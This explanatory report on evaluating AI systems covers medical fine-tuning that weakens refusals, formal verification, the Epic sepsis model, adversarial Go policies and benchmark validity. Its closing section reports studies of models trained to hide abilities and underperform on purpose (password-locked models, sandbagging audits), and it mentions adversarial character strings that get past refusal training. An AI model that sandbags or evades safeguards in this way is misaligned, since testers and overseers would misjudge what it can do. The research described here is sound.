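*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest change. Its benchmark, MedHarm, has 1,100 questions on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. A safe model should refuse to give harmful details or direct the person to appropriate help. About 40 percent of the questions include a professional excuse, such as a toxicology report. A language model judged whether the answers were unsafe, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91 percent of a sample of 200.

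The table shows three medical models from this study. "Instruct" means that Meta had already trained the starting model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Medical model | Starting model | Unsafe answers from starting model | Unsafe answers from medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 4.8% |
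| Aloe-Beta | Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 59.7% | 23.9% |

UltraMedical answered 47.5 percent of the questions with specific, usable instructions for causing harm. But the Medical-Finetuned model had the same starting point and changed very little. So medical training doesn't have to destroy a model's refusals, and the outcome depends heavily on how developers do the training. Li and colleagues don't establish which difference between the two training methods caused the different results.

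Aloe-Beta seems to be an exception, because its rate of unsafe answers fell by more than half. Li and colleagues credit the safety examples that its developers included in the medical training data. This is plausible, since JSL-Med, another medical model built on a pretrained Llama model, had no explicit safety training and gave unsafe answers 62.7 percent of the time.

However, Aloe-Beta's starting model had never learned to refuse. Someone choosing a model for a clinic would more likely compare Aloe-Beta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model of the same size, which gave unsafe answers 1.6 percent of the time. The safety examples probably helped, but they did not make Aloe-Beta as safe as that model.

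### Why UltraMedical improved in another study

Nakao and Takemoto tested language models as controllers of a hospital robot in a simulated patient room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another patient's medicine. The model could refuse or reply with a command in a fixed format, choosing from 11 robot skills. Another language model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

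In a comparison of 14 medical models with their general counterparts, seven of the medical models had lower violation rates. On average, the medical models' rates were 3.4 percentage points lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Aloe, Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM models did worse. MedGemma did better at 27 billion parameters but worse at 4 billion.

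One study of UltraMedical used MedHarm, which tests whether a model will write dangerous medical advice, while the robot study tested whether it would plan a harmful action. Nakao and Takemoto don't name the exact version of Llama in each pair, so the starting models may also have differed. But the results could have differed even with the same starting model. Every Llama model in the robot study had a violation rate above 60 percent, which left plenty of room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already almost perfect on MedHarm, so any large change from fine-tuning had to be for the worse.

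UltraMedical may also have become worse at controlling a robot. A model that produces fewer valid commands could violate fewer principles without understanding ethics any better. The published averages can't rule this out, because the test with harmless instructions counted explicit refusals rather than failed attempts.

Aloe was less safe than its general counterpart in the robot study and less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedHarm. It looks safer only when compared with a model that had no safety training, so its results conflict less than they seem to.

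Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's excellent score on MedHarm is also weak evidence that it would be safe controlling a robot. Switching from text to commands may affect safety as much as medical fine-tuning does. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier evidence that models refuse less reliably when they must answer in a structured format.

### Law, finance and coding

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found smaller effects in three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters. He fine-tuned each separately on healthcare, legal and financial data, then gave it 200 harmful requests. Compliance with these requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points in the two models that already had safety training. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training.

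The effect of specialised training on truthfulness depended on the model. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemma-2 2B lost 5.6 to 6.9 points after training on healthcare or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after training on law or finance.

An early version of these results overstated Llama 3.2 1B's compliance rate several times over. The scoring program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but it used a different apostrophe character from the model's output, so it counted many refusals as compliance. Paramkusham corrected the program and rescored the answers.

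Evidence on coding is thinner, apart from the deterioration that Schreiber and Goldstein saw after fine-tuning on secure code.

### Repairs without retraining

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repaired fine-tuned models by editing their parameters directly. They relied on earlier evidence that a single direction in a chat model's internal activity largely controls refusal. They found that direction by subtracting the original model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones.

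In a medical version of Llama 2, the signal along this direction was about a quarter weaker than in the original. The researchers edited the parameters of one layer to strengthen it again. The edit changes the layer's output as follows:

h′ = h + α(rᵀΠh)r

Here h is the output before the edit, r is the refusal direction, and α controls the strength of the edit. Π keeps only the part of the output that is typical of harmful requests. The expression in brackets measures how much of that part already points towards refusal.

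Suppose r has a length of 1 and α is 0.5. If a harmful request gives a measurement of 4, the edit adds 2 in the direction of refusal, compared with only 0.1 for a harmless request that gives 0.2. So the edit should have little effect on ordinary questions. It also adds no computation when people use the model.

The researchers applied this repair to medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 and to medical and financial versions of Gemma 2. Before the repair, 28.8 percent of harmful medical requests to the medical Llama succeeded, and afterwards 11.6 percent did. For harmful financial requests to the financial Gemma, the rate fell from 71.8 to 7.0 percent. Scores on tests of professional knowledge changed little, and false refusals of everyday instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points.

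Some attacks still worked after the repair. One method adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request to get past the model's refusal training. It succeeded against the legal Llama 66 percent of the time before the repair and 43 percent afterwards. Another kind of attack worked equally well against the financial Llama before and after the repair.

Chhabra and colleagues give the specialised models' scores before and after repair, but not the original chat models' scores on the same tests. Their results therefore show that the repair helps, but not whether it restores the original level of safety. They measured false refusals on general instructions, so it is also unclear how the repaired models treat legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as a doctor's question about a fatal drug interaction.

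That problem is clearer with filters, which check a request before the medical model sees it. In the MedHarm study, Meta's Llama Guard reduced OpenBioLLM's rate of unsafe answers from 61.8 to 0.1 percent. It also blocked either 64 or 74 of 1,000 harmless medical exam questions (the paper gives both figures). Blocked requests received only a standard refusal, with no safer advice. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked at most two of the harmless questions but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones.

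An easier remedy is to remind the model to behave responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto tried this on the 17 models with violation rates above 80 percent, and the average rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. The reminder also made the smallest MedGemma refuse 96.3 percent of harmless instructions, up from 7.0 percent.

Retraining with safety data is not a reliable alternative. Paramkusham mixed general conversations meant to preserve safety into the professional training data, and compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 9.6 points. People had preferred each added answer to another answer, but that doesn't guarantee that the added answers were refusals. Aloe-Beta's developers had used safety examples written for medicine, so the choice of examples may explain the different outcomes.

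### What an audit of the base model can tell a buyer

An audit of the starting model is still useful to someone buying a specialised version. It can describe the pretraining data and identify dangerous knowledge, much of which probably survives fine-tuning. It can also reveal weak spots to test in the specialised version. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of MedHarm questions overall but to 11.8 percent of those about illegal organ harvesting, where UltraMedical's rate was 92.7 percent.

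But the buyer can't learn from the audit how often the specialised model will refuse, because the same starting model gave unsafe answers 4.8 percent of the time after one kind of medical training and 61.2 percent after another. The buyer also needs to know the exact starting version. An audit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't cover Aloe-Beta, because Aloe-Beta's developers started from the pretrained version, without Meta's safety training.

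Someone has to repeat the behaviour tests on the finished product, whoever is legally responsible for the changes. The tests should include general harmful requests and ones specific to the field, with plausible professional excuses. Plain requests aren't enough, because the three Llama 2 models that Chhabra and colleagues studied refused all 100 plain requests, yet the attack with computer-generated strings succeeded 31 to 66 percent of the time before repair. The tests should also include longer conversations, since the II-Medical models did worst by the third message.

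The tester should also ask legitimate questions that sound dangerous, to check whether the model has become useless to professionals. A medical model also needs tests with patients who are confused or contradict themselves, and tests that change details such as the patient's sex or age. If the model will control equipment or fill in forms, the tests should use that format. Someone should check some of the scores by hand, because an error as small as the wrong apostrophe can look like a large drop in safety.

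Any later repair, filter or new instruction can change the results, so the affected tests need repeating after each change too. Testing takes far less computing power than training a model. Li and colleagues ran each open model on a single graphics processor, and a seller could reasonably do the same before describing a medical model as safe.

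## How is a system with one defined task tested, and what can be guaranteed?

A specialised medical model needs many kinds of test because it can still write almost anything. A task-specific system is easier to examine. For example, a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives each patient one score, which a tester can compare with what later happened to that patient.

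### What a defined task gives the tester

Wang and colleagues say that a defined task gives an evaluation three useful properties. The target is clear, because developers trained the system to produce a particular result and evaluators can measure how often it does. The scope is limited to inputs and uses that evaluators can describe in advance. Finally, other evaluators can reproduce the results.

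A clear target can still be wrong. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that people do many tasks without being able to state the rules they follow. A developer who can't write down a rule for recognising sepsis can instead collect old cases that doctors have labelled. The labels, including any mistakes in them, then become the target.

### Testing on held-out data

Developers usually test such a system on held-out data. Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 old loans. It picks 10,000 at random, sets them aside and trains a model on the other 40,000. It then uses the model to predict the outcomes of the 10,000. If the model gets 800 wrong, its measured error rate is 8 percent.

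A model that had only memorised the training loans would do badly on this test. The sample is also large enough that, if the loans are independent of one another, the true error rate for loans of this kind is probably within about half a percentage point of 8 percent.

The bank must not use the held-out loans to make decisions about the model. If it trains 200 versions and reports the best score on the same 10,000 loans, the top version probably came first partly by luck. The bank would need fresh loans to measure that version fairly.

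Wang and colleagues note that developers often reuse their training data pipeline for evaluation. A gap in the training data will then usually appear in the test data too. For example, a bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent them money. Its training and test data therefore both leave out the applicants it rejected, so the model could do well on the test and still misjudge people like them.

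### How much a clean record proves

Testers of safety-critical systems often want to know how rare failures are. If a system passes every test, a simple formula called the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate.

Suppose the system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

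(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. The true rate could be much lower, but a system that failed more often than once in 1,000 tests would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

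Under the rule, a very low acceptable failure rate requires a lot of testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, applied it to driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

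Injuries are more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles without one. But a car that causes few minor injuries might still cause too many deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. The calculation also assumes the car stays the same. If the company changes the driving software after 200 million miles, it has to justify counting those miles towards the new version.

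The formula also depends on the tests being independent and representative of real use. If 3,000 X-rays come from only 300 patients, they contain less information than if each came from a different person. Tests done only on dry roads give no limit on the failure rate on ice.

### Stating the conditions of use

Engineers have to say where and when people will use a driverless car before they can choose representative tests for it. These conditions are called the car's operational design domain. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives road layout, speed limits and weather as examples.

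Waymo, for example, operates its driverless taxis only within set areas of certain cities. It generally kept passengers on ordinary streets until November 2025, when it began offering freeway trips in and around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Freeways have higher speeds and few safe places to stop, so millions of miles on city streets could not show that the cars were ready for freeway driving.

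A large set of tests may include few in one of the permitted conditions. Suppose a car passes 3,000 representative tests, of which 30 were in fog. These results put an upper limit of 0.1 percent on its overall failure rate, but about 10 percent on its failure rate in fog. The manufacturer could test more in fog or remove fog from the operational design domain.

Removing fog from the operational design domain doesn't stop a car from driving into fog, because the domain restricts permitted use and leaves capability unchanged. The car needs some way to detect fog and stop safely, and engineers have to test that as well.

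The list of conditions can also leave out something important. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. The cars were on familiar streets, but so many lights rarely fail at once.

In many industries, engineers present their evidence as a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues define as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. A regulator may use it to decide whether to approve the system, much as medical regulators approve a device for a stated use.

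The same machine can need very different safety cases. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it has to limit its force when it touches frail people, who may move unpredictably. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, so the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

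Some car standards allow engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. In McDermid and colleagues' experience, this is difficult even for an electric motor, because the engineers would have to consider every possible arrangement, such as a single motor on the rear axle or one at each wheel. A component with only one function can therefore still be hard to assess if its surroundings are unknown.

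### Proving a property for every input

Tests cover only the inputs someone tries. Formal verification checks mathematically whether a property holds for every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied it to an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

The original design stored its advice in a table that took up more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers:

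- the distance to the other aircraft
- the direction of the other aircraft
- the other aircraft's heading
- the speed of the drone
- the speed of the other aircraft

The choice of network depends on two more facts, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The network then scores five possible instructions: turn gently or sharply to the left or right, or do nothing because there is no conflict.

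Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a network passed that many independent and representative tests, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about two in a million, with 95% confidence. But Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out particular mistakes altogether, which testing couldn't do because a network can behave badly on inputs between those tested.

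Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units of a common type called a ReLU. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If a program fixes which units pass on their numbers and which give zero, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations that standard methods can solve quickly. But 300 units with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

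A much smaller network shows how a program can avoid checking them all. Suppose it has one input, x, between 0 and 3, and its output is

y = 2 × max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 2 − x)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 5. The first part of y is at most 4 and the second is at most 2, so their sum can't exceed 6. That bound is too loose to prove the property, because it ignores that the two parts don't reach their maximums together.

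The program can split the range at x = 2. When x is 2 or less, each part is at most 2, so y is at most 4. When x is more than 2, the first part is at most 4 and the second is zero, so y is again at most 4. This one split proves the property for every value of x, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, used a more sophisticated method but also split the problem only when necessary. It searched for an input that would break a property, and proved the property if it could show that no such input existed. In one case, it proved that, within a specified range of situations, 42 networks would never report "no conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead. The 42 proofs took about eight hours in total.

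Other proofs were harder. For 41 networks, Reluplex proved a limit on the score for "no conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, but this took nearly 110 hours, and the program timed out on four more networks. Reluplex also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice. The two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a gentle left turn, so the network should have repeated that advice or reported no conflict, but it did neither. The engineers planned to retrain it.

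A network can fail a property because the engineers wrote the property too strictly, even when the network's behaviour is acceptable. This happened with another property, which required that "no conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft was distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

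El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that precise specification requires specialised systems, and that machine learning has not caught up with good practice in formal verification. ACAS Xu supports the first claim. It has only five inputs and five possible instructions, so engineers can write a useful safety rule for it in a line or two. It would be much harder to write an exact rule for good medical advice.

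Even a perfect proof about a network doesn't show that aircraft will avoid each other, because the sensors could give a wrong distance or the aircraft could turn too slowly. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with other research to check whether following the network's advice prevents collisions. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues more generally that safety belongs to the whole system, including its operators and organisation, and that developers can't build it into a model alone.

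### How far verification has come by 2026

Verification has become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest that included 186 ACAS Xu problems based on the same ten properties that Katz and colleagues used. Three programs solved all of them within the time limit of just under two minutes per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found an input that broke it in the other 47.

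ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters each. Researchers have also proved properties of larger networks, but these properties are often more limited. For an image classifier, they usually prove that no change up to a certain size can alter its answer for a particular picture, and the proof applies only to that picture.

One set of problems used networks that sort small colour pictures into ten categories, such as cats and lorries. The colour values run from 0 to 255, and the property being checked allowed each value to change by up to 2. The researchers trained the networks to be easy to verify and tried 10,000 pictures on each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

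Making a network more accurate can make it harder to verify. The standard network classified 83.5 percent of the pictures correctly. For 66.0 percent, the verification program also proved that no change of the permitted size could make the answer wrong. A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 percent, but the program proved this for fewer pictures, 60.3 percent. It ran out of time on 14.3 percent of pictures for the wider network and 6.6 percent for the standard one.

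When the permitted change was up to 8, the standard network had to be trained differently. It then classified only 57.2 percent of the pictures correctly, and 35.5 percent were proved to stay correctly classified under any permitted change. The guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy, and it doesn't cover ordinary differences such as a cat seen from behind.

Some problems do cover every situation within a system's stated range. In one set of 12, the networks help to show that an automatic controller will keep a machine within safe limits. Three programs solved all 12, but the networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

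Verification of language systems is still limited. The competition included two small classifiers that might be used to check messages before they reach a chatbot, one of them for medical questions. A larger language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier takes 30 of them as input. The researchers rewrote sentences in several ways and drew a box around the resulting numbers. A verification program then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

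The proof covers only the small classifier. It doesn't show that the language model will place every new rewording of a sentence inside the box. A person could therefore rephrase a question in a way the researchers hadn't tried and get past the classifier, even though the proof is valid.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier included to test how well verification scales, has 138 million parameters, while many of the language models described earlier have billions. Nobody has a comparable method for proving that a large chatbot will never give dangerous advice, partly because there is no exact definition of dangerous advice.

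The verification programs can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from one program, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked the required counterexample, and 58 from another. The competition's winning program had one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when programs disagree, they check by asking for an input that breaks the property. This check would miss the mistake if every program wrongly declared a property true.

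Computers also round numbers, so the network that runs on a machine can differ very slightly from the one in the proof. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding prevented Reluplex from giving a complete guarantee, and Ladner and colleagues still had to write special rules for inputs very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. This requirement would also make it less important who wrote the verification program. Stony Brook University researchers built the second-placed program, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant based on a general-purpose model. Vibecheck had no recorded errors and solved 3,108 of the main problems, compared with 3,164 for the winner.

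### A sepsis model in a different hospital

Most task-specific systems have no formal proof, so buyers depend on test results. The Epic sepsis model shows how misleading such results can be. Epic, which supplies electronic patient record software to many American hospitals, developed the model on about 405,000 patient visits in three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals were using it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. An external validation tests a finished model on data from a place that was not involved in its development. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

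Wong and colleagues measured how well the model's scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. It still raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

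Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Changing the threshold could reduce either the missed cases or the false alarms, but it would not improve the figure of 0.63, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In 2022, Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data first.

In this case, the assumption that the original test patients were representative of those in Michigan was false. Hospitals differ in their patients, how often they order blood tests and how they record treatment. Testing on another million visits to the first three health systems would have measured the model's performance there more precisely, but would not have shown how it would perform elsewhere. The formula for error in a new domain could not have replaced the Michigan study either, because using it requires correct labels from the new hospital.

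The target was also less clear than it looked, because no single test determines whether a patient has sepsis or when it began. Two hospitals can therefore label similar cases differently, which may explain some of the gap between Epic's figures and those from Michigan. Either way, a hospital that wanted early warnings could not rely on the published score.

A hospital can reduce this risk by running a model on its own patients before doctors see the alerts, and comparing the predictions with what happened. It has to repeat the check from time to time because patients and treatments change.

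### A Go program against a weak opponent

The board game Go seems ideal for testing an AI system. Its rules are exact, every position fits on a 19-by-19 board, the winner is clear, and the game doesn't change from one site to another. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than the best humans.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, by leading it into positions where KataGo made serious mistakes. Their program was a poor Go player, and human amateurs could beat it.

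The approach that worked against KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and a strong human player learned to use it without help from a computer.

In this case, it was wrong to assume that test games were representative of the games KataGo would face. If KataGo had won 3,000 games in a row against ordinary amateurs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its rate of defeat, but only against similar opponents. An opponent looking for a weakness can steer every game into a position that almost never occurs by chance.

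The opponent made only legal moves, so all the games were within KataGo's intended scope, and a rule limiting it to playing Go would not have helped. The target was clear and other researchers could reproduce the result. Wang and colleagues' three properties make a test easier to run and interpret, but they don't ensure that it includes the worst cases.

KataGo's developers began training it on examples of the mistake. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, as well as training the program repeatedly against new attackers and replacing its neural network with a different type. Some defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

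The researchers had to train a new opponent against each defended program to find out whether the repair worked, because a tester who only repeated the old attack might have declared the problem solved. Even if the new opponent had failed, that would not have proved that the repair worked, since someone else might have found a better opponent.

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so checking them one by one is impossible. A formal proof could in principle cover them all, but it would be difficult because KataGo's network is much larger than those of ACAS Xu and the program also searches through possible future moves. It would also be difficult to define exactly what counts as a serious mistake in every position.

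How much this matters depends on whether anyone gains by making the system fail. Patients don't usually try to fool a sepsis model, so a representative sample from the same hospital can give a useful estimate of its error rate. But fraudsters change their behaviour to get past a bank's fraud detector, so the bank needs people to attack the detector before criminals do, and to try new methods each time it fixes a weakness.

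## How is a general-purpose model tested, and what do the tests miss?

A bank testing a fraud detector knows that every input will be a transaction. People send a general-purpose model tax forms, blood test results, love letters and code, and nobody can say in advance how much of each, so a tester has no single population of inputs to sample.

A developer could get a fair picture of how a model was used last month by sampling that month's conversations, but the mix of uses changes whenever a hospital or a games company builds a product on the model, or the developer connects it to people's email.

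Wang and colleagues conclude that a general model lacks all three properties that make a defined task easy to test. It has no clear target, because its developers trained it to predict text rather than to do a particular job. Its inputs have no boundary. Firms also adapt it with such varied prompts and fine-tuning that it can behave very differently on what looks like the same task.

### Rare subjects in a large sample

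Suppose a tester picks 3,000 conversations at random and the model handles all of them safely. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.1 percent. But if only one conversation in 1,000 is about poisons, about three of the tests bear on that subject. The rule is too rough for so few tests, so the tester has to solve the original equation:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.63

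The clean record therefore doesn't rule out a model that gives dangerous answers to 63 percent of questions about poisons. A rate of 60 percent on that subject would add only 0.06 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is within the limit, but at ten million conversations a day it would produce 6,000 dangerous answers daily.

The tester can do much better by writing questions about poisons. If the model answers 300 of them safely, the limit for that subject falls to about 1 percent. Random sampling would need about 300,000 conversations to include 300 such questions.

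However, the tester has to think of testing for poisons in the first place, and for every other subject that might be dangerous. The 300 questions also have to resemble the ones people will ask, but nobody has a representative sample of questions from people who want to poison someone. Wording matters a great deal too, as it did for the single-purpose assistants that answered off-topic questions when they were disguised.

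### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is cheap to run and lets people compare models, but it measures only average performance on that set. Scores on small benchmarks are also noisy. If a model gets 80 percent of 200 questions right, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so another model's score of 82 percent could easily be higher by chance.

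In red-teaming, experts try to make the model fail. For example, a virologist might spend a week trying to get its help with a dangerous experiment. This can find failures that random questions would almost never reach, much as a specially trained opponent found KataGo's weakness. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but if the experts find none, others with more time or different skills still might. Red-teaming also doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the experts choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble.

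Agent tasks test whether a model can finish a whole job. The tester gives it a goal and tools, such as a computer with programming software, and it works through many steps on its own. An early mistake can ruin all the later steps, so a model that answers separate questions well may still fail.

A human-uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the model, then compare the results with and without it. These trials come closest to measuring what a government worried about misuse wants to know, but they are slow and expensive.

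METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran one such trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Much better tools have since replaced the ones they used, so the result is weak evidence about programming today. It is still a good reason not to rely on users' own estimates of how much a model helps.

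Better tools also make the trial harder to repeat. When METR began a larger follow-up, some programmers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI. Leaving out those tasks may cause a trial to understate the benefit of AI.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading. For example, part of the score on the biology exam that rewarded choosing the longest answer measured the question writers' habits.

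Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) checked questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that developers have used for years. They found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined, so even someone who knew virology perfectly would have scored badly on that section.

Even a well-written test can be a poor predictor of how a model performs in real work. Wang and colleagues observe that benchmark tasks often don't resemble what people do with general models. They add that harm depends on the model and its setting together, so testing the model alone leaves out the staff, instructions and software around it. A model that answers exam questions about drug doses well may still be dangerous in a clinic where nobody checks its answers.

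Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, which probably makes progress look more general than it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models in these fields, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy. Epoch AI cautions that tasks that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

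The feature that makes a task convenient to test therefore also makes it convenient to train on. A rising programming score is good evidence about how well a model programs, but weaker evidence about how well it advises a grieving customer.

### Why a score is a lower limit on capability

To find out what a model can do, a tester has to bring out its best performance. The simplest of several ways to do this is to improve the prompt, such as by adding worked examples or telling the model to check its answer. Adding a single sentence to the prompt greatly changed Llama-3.3's results in the tests of single-purpose assistants.

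The software around the model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with different software. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the model was the same both times. The standard software removed the model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies could compete on equal terms, while the other software let the model keep it.

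OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is better for comparing companies, while the higher one shows what Astra can do when someone sets it up well. Neither measures how Astra would do outside games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning from the test's organisers that closed puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

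A tester can also use more computation, for example by letting the model try many times. Suppose it solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. This helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. That is easy when guessing the combination to a safe, but a novice with 20 recipes for a chemical may not know which one works.

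Fine-tuning on examples of the task is usually the strongest method. It needs access to the model's parameters or to a fine-tuning service, which outside testers often lack.

A model that solves a problem under any of these conditions has the ability to solve it, but if it fails, the tester learns only that those conditions weren't enough. A score is therefore a lower limit on capability. Someone who treated Astra's 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 as its upper limit would have been wrong by 37 points, even though the model hadn't changed.

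Tests for dangerous abilities need to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Testers can make a reasonable case for such a limit by trying harder than any likely attacker would, with more expertise, more computation and fine-tuning. The case weakens over time because people keep inventing better prompts and software. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, since their developers can't take back downloaded copies.

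### Models with hidden abilities

Elicitation methods are hard to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows the best it can do. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do well on a task when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't.

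The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, even when all of them came from a narrow field. Without demonstrations, the researchers could score the model's own attempts and use reinforcement learning, which also often worked, but less reliably.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the lock stronger with circuit breaking, the unlearning method described earlier. Better prompts could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning could recover it from the models with the stronger lock. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that those models were poor programmers.

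A later experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), examined whether testers could tell which models were hiding abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere split into two teams. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other team could not reliably identify those models. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance.

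That fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. But the new score gives the tester a better estimate of what the model can do, which is often more useful to know.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model that improves greatly after a handful of examples probably had the ability already, but the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data took hundreds of millions of tokens to retrain, which looks much more like learning.

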